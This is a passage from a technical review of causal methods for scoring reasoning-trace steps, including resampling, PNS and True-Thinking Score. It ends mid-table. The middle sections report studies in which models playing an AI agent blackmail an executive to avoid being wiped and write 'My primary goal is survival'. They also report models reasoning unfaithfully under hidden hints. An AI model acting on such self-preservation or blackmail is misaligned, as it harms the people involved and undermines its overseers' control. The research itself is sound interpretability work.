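Resampling and forced answers give different results on a trace in which the model is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. Accuracy across rollouts declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits the result needs. The model then computes 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. Forcing an answer doesn't show the importance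 of sentence 13, because a model that has to answer immediately can't carry out the plan. Bogdan and Macar add that just reading a trace often won't reveal its most important sentences.

Suppose a trace contains a plan followed by the calculation it calls for, with these invented rates of correct answers:

| | Forced answer | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 30% |
| After the plan | 5% | 90% |
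| After the calculation | 90% | 92% |

With forced answers, the calculation scores 85 points and the plan scores none. With resampling, the plan scores 60 points and the calculation scores 2, because the model almost always does the calculation once it has the plan. Both sets of scores are correct, because forcing an answer tests whether the model can already state the result, while resampling tests which answer it is likely to reach if it keeps reasoning.

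Forced answers are the better guide for deciding when to stop a trace early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the logits of possible answers at the end of each reasoning step to find when the answer becomes stable. This often happened in a single step well before the reasoning ended, and later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. But the step at which the answer becomes stable is not necessarily the one that determined it. In the table, the model commits at the calculation, although the plan had already made the outcome likely.

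### When the removed idea comes back

If the model drops a sentence, it may write the same thing three sentences later. Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence at the position where resampling begins, so it can miss the effect of removing an idea entirely. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a measure called resilience. They resample from the position of the target sentence and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to it. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from the position of the new sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing.

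They then compute a stricter importance score, counterfactual++, from rollouts in which no similar sentence appears at any later position j:

D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a blackmail scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI agent with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive, Kyle, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The presence of these sentences does not show that they caused the blackmail.

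The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Plain counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across sentence types. With counterfactual++, plans scored higher, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds of resampling.

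A KL divergence of K means that no outcome's probability changed by more than √(K/2). For K between 0.001 and 0.003, this limit is 2 to 4 percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements look more like rationalizations than causes of the decision. When they inserted statements about self-preservation into traces, the rate of blackmail hardly changed either.

The result for plans is harder to interpret, because counterfactual++ selects rollouts by what the model wrote later. A rollout that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan to blackmail, so excluding every rollout with such a plan excludes most of those that end in blackmail. This can inflate the plan's score even if the original sentence had no influence on the decision. It is less of a problem for self-preservation, where the score stayed close to zero.

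Two batches of 100 rollouts from the same evenly balanced two-way outcome would differ by a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average by chance alone. The scores for self-preservation sentences are several times smaller, which suggests that the decision was already nearly certain at many of them, or that the calculation pooled many rollouts. If the decision was nearly certain, no sentence at that point could have changed it much.

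Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. The experiment removed sentences from the reasoning, but the emails still contained the threat to wipe the model. The model could respond to that threat without writing that it wants to survive.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

Lanham and colleagues tested whether reasoning matters by inserting mistakes that another model had written. Macar and colleagues argue that tests using such edits can underestimate the influence of reasoning because the edits are off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. An on-policy edit is one the model might have written.

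To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, the researchers added sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or from whistleblowing, which in this scenario also means exposing private information. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences, proposed alternatives, questioned the approach or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

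Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior. The difference remained when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of at the five most important ones in each trace. It also remained when an agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote the off-policy sentences, so high probability alone does not seem to make an edit effective.

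Macar and colleagues also rated whether the text immediately after an insertion ignored it, acknowledged it or switched to a different plan. They repeated this on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
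| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other edits, but resampled sentences changed its plan only slightly more often. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The advantage of resampled sentences may therefore be limited to certain tasks.

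The wording of the edits may also explain part of the difference. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the model's idea that someone might have obtained Kyle's passcode, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost any claim. A resampled sentence can have a larger effect because it makes a more relevant objection, not only because the model might have written it. Testing a handwritten objection to the same idea would help separate these explanations.

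Other researchers have seen models disregard inserted text. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that a model given a hint inside its reasoning either ended the reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" and returned to its own approach. The researchers rewrote the hints in the model's style and began each one with a statement that the reasoning was not finished. For the 200 tokens after each hint, they also prevented the model from ending its reasoning or using any of a list of words like "Wait".

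In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether their reasoning had been changed and found only very modest accuracy. The models were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. An inserted sentence may therefore fail because the surrounding text supports a different continuation, even when the model can't report that the text was changed.

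### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

A model can be influenced by something it never mentions. Suppose a prompt includes the remark "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model chooses B after reasoning that never mentions the professor. The hint may have changed the reasoning, which then led to B, or the model may have chosen B first and then written an argument for it.

Macar and colleagues investigated this with 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For each question, a hint towards a wrong answer raised the share of runs giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. They chose one trace per question that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first i sentences of the trace, and generated 100 rollouts. Repeating this for every i shows how much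 of the shift towards the hinted answer the written sentences produce without the hint.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace, the share of hinted answers rose, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. They describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many decisions about what to recall, what to emphasize and when to reconsider. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Examples in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* fit this description. In one, a model given a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must remain unobstructed.

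The transplant shows that the written reasoning still biases the model after the hint is removed, but the hint may not have caused all of that bias, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and 35% with a hint towards B. Up to 20 of every 35 hinted runs that end in B might have done so anyway, and their traces would also lead towards B. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would provide the missing comparison.

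*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) adapts the experiment to 40 medical traces that reach an answer suggested by a misleading cue but never mention the cue. It summarizes each curve by its average height and by the point in the trace where the suggested answer first reaches a probability of one half. These summaries make it easier to compare how early the influence appears in different traces, but they have the same selection problem.

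### Separating real changes from sampling noise

Estimates from rollouts are noisy. If the probability of an outcome is p, the standard error of an estimate from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two independent estimates, the variances add. With 50 rollouts each and p near one half, this gives

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = √0.01 = 0.1

A step with no effect would therefore often appear to change the probability by 10 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 20 points in either direction. Even with 100 rollouts, the standard error is 7 points. Testing every step separately in a 300-step trace would also produce about 15 false positives at the 5% level.

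Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts per step. They calculate that comparing two neighboring positions has an 80% chance of detecting a change in probability only if the change is about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change equally reliably would take about 392 rollouts at each position. They instead assume that the probability stays constant for a while and then jumps. An algorithm divides the trace into segments with roughly constant probability and combines the rollouts within each one. With a 25-step segment (1,250 rollouts) on each side of a jump, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points.

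The researchers set the algorithm so that it finds a false jump in at most 2% of simulated traces where nothing changes. They call a step consequential only if the probability is at least 95% that its jump exceeds 10 points and they can attribute the jump to that step alone. Of the 17,310 jumps the algorithm found for the model's own final answer, 7,563 met both conditions.

Resampling distinguishes the two similar-looking self-checks mentioned earlier, which come from one response to a geometry problem. Step 220, where the model questioned the problem setup in general, had no effect. Step 305, where it questioned the coordinates of point A, raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. The standard error of this difference is about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

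Du and colleagues also split the rollouts at random into two halves and checked whether steps selected from one half met the same criterion in the other. Between 97% and 99% of consequential steps did, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps picked out by separate tests. The method handles gradual changes poorly. In simulations where a rise was spread over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step in 81% of cases. The researchers estimate that gradual changes occur in about 4% to 13% of real traces when the outcome is the model's own answer.

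Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one set of mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B in ordinary mode and about 0.5% in thinking mode. These figures count only large, abrupt changes that the method could locate exactly. In simulations, the method found a true 15-point jump only about half the time, so it will have missed some smaller effects.

The kinds of step that were consequential also differ somewhat from the earlier findings. In correct responses from the small Qwen3 model, expressions of uncertainty and checks were consequential most often in ordinary mode, and calculations and expressions of uncertainty were in thinking mode. Bogdan and colleagues had found low counterfactual importance for checks and calculations, though uncertainty and backtracking rank high in both studies. The studies differ in their models, problems, units and scores, so the claim that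 plans matter more than calculations should not be taken as a general law.

### The cost of rollouts

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. The 20 traces of Bogdan and colleagues contain about 2,900 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence makes 290,000 rollouts. If each rollout is as long as the text it replaces, that is roughly 600 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to analysis afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works.

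*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already combined resampling at individual tokens with a search for abrupt changes. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much sampling this approach requires. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, taking 200 continuations for each likely next token or sentence. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, so most of the small fluctuations along a trace were sampling noise and don't show that every step matters a little.

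Bigelow and colleagues reduce noise by smoothing estimates across neighboring positions, but not across abrupt changes. With 5 continuations at every fourth token, the smoothed estimates were as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 25. With 100 continuations, smoothing did not help. At the largest changes, of 20 points or more, it was slightly worse than the raw data. A first pass could use smoothing with few continuations to find promising parts of a trace, and a second could sample more continuations around the apparent jumps.

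Macar and colleagues saved computation differently when they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. For each of eight résumés and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Because this design measures the average effect of a kind of sentence, it doesn't measure how important a step is in one trace.

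The study also shows that a sentence can predict the answer without affecting it much. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence had a very small effect because the earlier reasoning had already led to that answer.

Limiting the length of rollouts reduces computation but can create false turning points, since a later starting point may do better simply because the remaining work fits within the limit. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, allowed two small models 1,024 further reasoning tokens from various points in their traces. He compared these rollouts with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens, including those already in the trace. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a point where, by his criteria, the existing reasoning gave a benefit that a fresh attempt could not match.

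In all nine cases where the total number of tokens matched exactly, continuing the existing reasoning did better than starting again, typically by 31 percentage points. But in most of the cases Bulut examined closely, a fresh attempt could reach the same threshold with more tokens, so the existing reasoning mainly saved computation. Resampling studies therefore need token limits high enough for rollouts from early steps to finish. Otherwise, a change in the number of completed answers may look like the effect of a step.

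### Deciding when two sentences differ

Counterfactual importance depends on how the embedding model scores similarity in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences. About half of the resampled sentences therefore count as different, whether or not their meaning differs from the original.

Similar wording can also be misleading. "6 × 256 = 1536" and "6 × 256 = 1546" may have very similar vectors, although the error in the second could make the final answer wrong. In the hexadecimal problem, one resampled alternative to sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which proposes the same plan and led to the right answer. If the filter counts this alternative as different, sentence 13 will appear less important than it was.

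Resampling a plan often produced another idea, but resampling a calculation more often produced a similar sentence, leaving few different alternatives to study. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts differ. This probably does not explain why calculations score low, since KL divergence cannot be negative and noise in small samples tends to increase it. Du and colleagues use the plain advantage, which avoids filtering out similar sentences but gives a score near zero to a step that the model nearly always writes.

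### Steps that matter when the outcome is already certain

If every rollout from a given step reaches the same answer, no on-policy alternative to a later step can change that answer. Resampling therefore gives every later step a score of zero, even if the model uses that step.

Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 personal stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Readers had clearly agreed that each author was. One version of the prompt misleadingly added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. With this cue, the model judged the author not in the wrong 95% of the time, up from 37% without it. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% of responses with it.

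Du and colleagues call reasoning without consequential steps uninformative. In the example they show in detail, the cue made the final answer almost certain from the beginning, so no later step could raise its probability much. This does not prove that the answer would have stayed the same without the reasoning, because every rollout started with the cue in the prompt and the model could write new reasoning towards the expert's answer each time. In the transplant experiment, the researchers removed the hint, and the written sentences had a clear effect. The same trace could therefore have almost no consequential steps while the hint is present and still influence the answer when the hint is removed.

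The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding about thinking mode. With thinking mode on, the share of responses in which a correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this as problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". But each rollout includes all the reasoning that the model writes after the step where the rollout starts. A high probability at the first step therefore shows that the model will reliably solve the problem if it can reason, not that it could answer without reasoning.

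Du and colleagues describe a case in which a necessary step gets no credit. A model evaluates a logical expression such as (true and false) or (not true), and one step works out that "true and false" is false. Since "not true" is also false, the final result depends on this step, and a wrong value there might lead to a wrong answer. But if the model is good enough to reach the right answer in every rollout, whether the rollouts start before or after the step, the step's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

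They do not regard this as a flaw, because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the outcome. This definition of importance is reasonable for finding the turning points in a difficult problem, but poor for determining which lines of a reliable calculation the model uses. That requires putting a wrong or altered value into the step, which the model would rarely do by itself.

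## Scores of causal necessity and sufficiency

Resampling measures how much a step changes the probability of an outcome. Some researchers instead score steps by whether they were necessary for the answer and whether they were sufficient to produce it, using Pearl's general definitions for causes. The scores match those definitions only under certain assumptions, which the experiments often don't meet.

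### Pearl's three probabilities

In *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) consider a cause that is present (x) or absent (x′) and an outcome that occurs (y) or does not (y′). Y(x) is the outcome that would follow if someone set the cause to x.

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(x′) = y′ | x, y)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(x) = y | x′, y′)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′)

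PN and PS are the necessity and sufficiency from the first section, generalized to any cause. PNS is the share of all cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it. The three satisfy PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS.

An experiment usually gives only limits on PNS too:

max[0, P(Y(x) = y) − P(Y(x′) = y)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y(x) = y), P(Y(x′) = y′)]

In the percentage problem from the first section, with success rates of 96% and 40%, PNS lies between 0.56 and 0.60. Under monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome, PNS is exactly 0.56.

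PN can differ greatly from an average effect. In a hypothetical lawsuit that Tian and Pearl discuss, 16 of 1,000 patients die when an experiment assigns them a drug, and 14 of 1,000 die without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The experiment alone suggests that the drug caused (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%, of deaths among those who took it. Combining both datasets gives a PN of 1, so every user who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so a patient's choice was related to their health. When all runs of a language model share the same preceding text, the step it samples is not related to any such background difference between runs. This condition is called exogeneity.

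### PNS for a reasoning step

Yu and colleagues apply sufficiency to a whole trace and necessity to a single step. A trace S is sufficient to the degree that using it would turn a wrong answer into the right one, y. A step sₜ is necessary to the degree that a right answer would become wrong if an incorrect step took its place and the model wrote the later steps anew. Calling the altered trace S′ and the answer it leads to A(S′), they define

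PNS(sₜ) = P(A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y)

Their main lemma assumes that the original trace always leads to the right answer. The right answers under S then divide into runs that would fail under S′ and runs that would succeed:

1 = P(A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y) + P(A(S) = y and A(S′) = y)

The first term is PNS. The second is just P(A(S′) = y), because A(S) = y holds in every run. Therefore

PNS(sₜ) = 1 − P(A(S′) = y)

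If 3 of 10 altered traces still reach the right answer, the estimated PNS is 0.7. With only ten rollouts, the standard error is about 0.14.

The lemma is correct and doesn't require monotonicity. It also follows from Tian and Pearl's bounds, which coincide when the original trace always succeeds. But PNS then measures little about sufficiency, despite its name. Once sufficiency is certain, PNS equals the failure rate after replacement. This is the previous section's advantage over alternative steps, with the original step's success rate set to 1.

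The formula can mislead when the original trace doesn't always succeed. If a model answers correctly in 60% of runs both with the original step and with its replacement, the step scores 0.4, even though replacing it doesn't change the success rate. Sampling from the original trace as well, as resampling methods do, corrects this.

### The pruning algorithm

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues takes a question, a trace, the correct answer and a threshold α, and proceeds as follows:

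1. Generate an answer from the original trace. If it is wrong, stop, because the trace is not sufficient.
2. Take the steps in order. For each step, write an alternative from the steps before it.
3. Have a rollout model continue from the alternative k times. The new text must differ in meaning from the original step and from everything that followed it.
4. Have a validation model score each of the k new traces.
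5. Subtract the average score from 1 to estimate the step's PNS.
6. Keep the step if its PNS exceeds α, and drop it otherwise.
7. Return the steps that remain.

Line 1 checks sufficiency with a single answer, so a trace that succeeds 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing. If it passes, the algorithm treats it as one that always succeeds.

The definition calls for an incorrect step, but the prompts used in line 2 instruct the model to continue solving the problem. The "prompt-based" version adds that the next step must not match the meaning of the original. The "direct" version supplies only the question and the steps so far, so the model can repeat the original step. Both versions test whether the model can do without the original step, rather than whether it relies on that step's content.

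The requirement in line 3 can inflate scores. The original trace normally ends by stating the answer, which any successful continuation must also state. A strict filter would therefore reject successful continuations, but loosening it would allow continuations that restore the original step.

The lemma concerns whether answers are right or wrong, but the validation model in line 4 also checks coherence and logical integrity. A continuation with the right answer but clumsy reasoning could therefore make the replaced step look more necessary. In a third version, called "external", a different model writes the continuations. Yu and colleagues describe this model as more capable, yet they use DeepSeek-V3, which started at 25.0% on AIME problems, to continue the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which started at 79.2%. A step may then score high because V3 fails without it, even if R1 would not.

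The algorithm as written doesn't check that the remaining steps still lead to the answer. If a model can solve an easy problem from any starting point, every step would have a PNS of 0, and the algorithm would return an empty trace.

### Shorter traces with higher accuracy

These results are for the direct version with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues count each stretch of text between spaces as one token, so their token counts are closer to word counts.

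| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 113.8 | 26.6 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 | 90.4 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 281.8 | 169.4 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| AIME | 531.3 | 522.7 | 16.7% | 23.3% |

The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret because the algorithm has access to the correct answer. It also stops when the first answer is wrong, so it has no step for repairing a wrong trace. The later figures may include answers from new continuations. Giving a model several attempts and checking them against the correct answer would raise accuracy regardless of which steps the attempts contained. The method can prepare examples from problems with known answers, but it can't shorten a trace when the answer is unknown.

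Du and colleagues expect individual steps to matter less on easy datasets, and possibly on ones that were part of the training data, because the written reasoning there is largely superfluous. This makes the large cut on GSM8K less surprising, where DeepSeek-V3's traces shrank to an average of 1.3 steps. The cut on AIME may be tiny because only about one trace in six was correct to begin with, so the algorithm had few traces to prune.

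Yu and colleagues also report that average PNS rose after pruning, in samples of 15 problems per setting and again in samples of 30. But pruning the steps with the lowest PNS will tend to raise the average even if PNS measures nothing of interest.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with the pruned traces

A better test is whether the pruned traces help models on new problems. Yu and colleagues put three examples in the prompt, each showing a long solution and its pruned version. Compared with prompts containing ordinary long examples, these prompts shortened responses in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark and raised accuracy in nine. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 97.6% to 99.9% with a third of the tokens, but Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

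The prompt with pruned examples also includes instructions to be accurate, avoid redundant steps and learn from the contrast between the two solutions. The three competing methods for short reasoning use only brief instructions, without examples. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the choice of steps from the effects of the examples and the extra instructions. A comparison with examples shortened by another method, using the same instructions, would isolate the contribution of PNS.

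Fine-tuning comes closer to such a comparison. Yu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 traces, either in full or after pruning and a manual check. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Before training | Unpruned traces | Pruned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 37.6% (751 tokens) | 43.2% (1,271) | 47.2% (740) |
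| GSM8K | 77.9% (332) | 83.4% (621) | 84.2% (328) |
| MATH-500 | 76.4% (1,442) | 81.6% (1,457) | 78.2% (912) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% (4,002) | 20.0% (3,796) | 23.3% (2,948) |

On MATH-500, training on unpruned traces gave 17 more correct answers out of 500 than training on pruned ones, with responses 60% longer. Pruning may have removed something worth teaching, or the longer responses may have given the model more chances to find its errors. The other two models did better on MATH-500 with pruned traces. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 86.7% with pruned traces and 59.8% with unpruned ones, but most of that gap arose because training on unpruned traces lowered its score from 85.8%.

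These experiments show that the pruned traces are useful for training. They don't show that a causal score selects steps better than attention weights, likelihoods or deletion, because the main experiments include no pruning baseline based on any of them. Yu and colleagues also omit random pruning, which earlier comparisons of likelihood scores found hard to outperform.

*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) compares a different pruning method, PACE, with random pruning. On GSM8K, PACE used 31% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. Random pruning lowered accuracy to 66.7%, but it removed 50%, so part of the gap may come from the heavier pruning.

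### Reuse and objections

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that pruning raised the average PNS across ten questions from 0.41 to 0.88. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on the original method, so this isn't an independent replication, and the rise is circular in the same way as before.

A more basic objection, which Tian and Pearl themselves note, is that PN and PS are "too crude" for scenarios with several stages, where the definition must include the process between cause and effect. A trace is such a process. Suppose a model computes 12 in one step and uses it in the next, but would have reached 12 by another method if the first step had come out differently. The first step's PN is close to zero, even though it supplied the number in the actual run.

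*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes a related objection, using the example of a bank that applies different, partly random rules to women's and men's loan applications. PN, PS and PNS give the wrong cause for one applicant's denial because they lack a "witness", a set of facts kept as they actually were while the suspected cause is changed. For a trace, a witness could be the fact that the model never used its other method. None of the scores in this section holds such facts fixed in a principled way.

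### Mediation through the whole trace

An earlier approach measures how much of a question's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, treat the trace as a mediator, a variable that lies between a cause and its outcome. They start with a question such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and change it, in this case to ask about Neptune. They then combine each question with the trace for either one. Writing Acc(q, r) for accuracy with question q and trace r, where 0 marks the original and 1 the altered version:

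- Direct effect: Acc(0, 0) − Acc(1, 0)
- Indirect effect: Acc(0, 0) − Acc(0, 1)

A large indirect effect means that the model follows the trace even when it belongs to another question. When models used traces they had written themselves, the effects in percentage points were:

| Task and model | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions): ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
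| StrategyQA: GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K: ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

Corrupting a model's reasoning can have a small effect either because the model ignores the reasoning or because it corrects the errors, and the size of the effect alone doesn't distinguish the two. GPT-4, for example, had a low indirect effect on GSM8K. When Paul and colleagues read its responses, they found that it considered the altered steps incorrect and went on to write correct ones, which required taking the altered steps into account.

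The source of the trace also mattered on StrategyQA, where ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 15.3 points to 2.6 when GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. On GSM8K the effect hardly changed. The StrategyQA result resembles the later finding that models sometimes disregard text they would not have written.

Paul and colleagues also trained small models to depend more on their traces, with a method called FRODO. Part of the training rewards a model for giving the wrong answer that a counterfactual trace implies. On StrategyQA, a 3-billion-parameter model had an indirect effect of 39.9 points with FRODO, compared with 32.2 with ordinary training on traces, and its accuracy was also higher. Greater dependence on the trace makes the trace a better guide to the answer, but also makes the model more likely to follow a mistake in it.

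### The True-Thinking Score

Paul and colleagues measure the effect of a whole trace, while the True-Thinking Score (TTS) from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* applies to single steps. In a post about the first version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain that a step can combine with earlier ones in two ways. In an "and" relation, the answer depends on both the step and the earlier ones, so corrupting the step changes the answer. In an "or" relation, either is enough, so corrupting a check that repeats an earlier result may not change the answer.

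The score therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in them altered. Each time, the researchers compare the original step with an altered version, cut the trace there and prompt for the result. The outcome is the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. The difference is an average treatment effect, or ATE:

ATE(context) = P(y* | context, original step) − P(y* | context, altered step)

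TTS = ½ (|ATE(intact)| + |ATE(altered)|)

Suppose that, with the earlier steps intact, y* has a probability of 0.95 after the original step and 0.90 after the altered one. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The effects are 0.05 and 0.50, so the TTS is 0.275. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have made the step look nearly useless.

Zhao and colleagues call the two effects necessity and sufficiency, but they are differences between interventions, not Pearl's probabilities. If the step can only help, Pearl's probability of necessity in the intact context is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and his probability of sufficiency in the altered context is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. TTS also uses absolute values, so a step that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it.

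*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* criticizes PNS for considering only unchanged earlier steps, and equates it with the first half of TTS. The criticism is fair, but the two measures still differ because Yu and colleagues let the model regenerate the rest of the trace, whereas TTS forces an answer immediately.

### How many steps score low

The 2026 revision calls steps with a TTS of at most 0.005 decorative. On the MATH benchmark, such steps make up nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation's traces on AIME problems, the average TTS was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps exceeded 0.3.

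Self-verification steps can also score low. In the first version, Zhao and colleagues found that about 12% of these steps from the 7-billion-parameter model and 21% from a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005. Chen and colleagues found that checks after an answer rarely led to substantive revisions, although prompting for richer reflection corrected 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed.

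These shares depend heavily on forced answers, which undervalue early steps as well as plans. If the probability of y* is 0.001 with either version of an early step, the TTS is close to zero, even if every later step uses the number in it. Later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect when the model has to answer immediately. "Decorative" is therefore too strong a word for many of the low-scoring steps.

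The way the researchers alter steps creates further problems. They add a random offset between −3 and 3, excluding 0, to the numbers in a step, and delete steps that have no numbers. For CommonsenseQA, where few steps contain numbers, they instead used subtle distortions written by GPT-5, such as replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". Scores for steps with changed numbers and scores for deleted steps are not strictly comparable, because a false number gives the model something to follow and a deletion does not. A model may also recognize a false number and correct it, as GPT-4 did in the work of Paul and colleagues.

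One of the paper's examples shows how the numerical method can fail. The problem is to simplify a trigonometric expression, and the model derives cot x before checking it. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a billion in both contexts, so the check counts as decorative. But the text before the check already states "cot x", which contains no number to alter, so the supposedly weakened context still contained the answer. No check could have raised the answer's probability much.

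Even when the method alters the earlier result, the second test puts a correct step in a context full of errors. The step scores low if the model follows the errors, but the model might still use that step when the rest of the trace agrees with it.

The 0.005 threshold means that the two effects add up to at most one percentage point, which is a strict standard for "no effect" in these tests. The researchers support it indirectly with a steering experiment, in which steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero. The threshold doesn't help with an early step whose effect appears only later, because the test never measures that effect.

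Calculations were the most common type of low-scoring step. The researchers sorted steps by keywords and symbols, and counted a step as a calculation if it contained digits or equations and didn't fit a more specific type. Calculations may therefore be the most common low-scoring type simply because mathematics traces contain so many of them.

### Pruning by TTS and the 66% figure

To test the score, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and had the model answer from the remaining steps. Removing up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This shows that TTS can identify steps the model doesn't need when it answers immediately. The test is partly circular, as with AttriCoT's perturbation curves, because the score already measures the effect on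 an immediate answer.

They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. TokenSkip trains on traces shortened by a separate compression model. ST-ICL trains on concise traces the model wrote after seeing short examples.

| Training | MATH: accuracy | MATH: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
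| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
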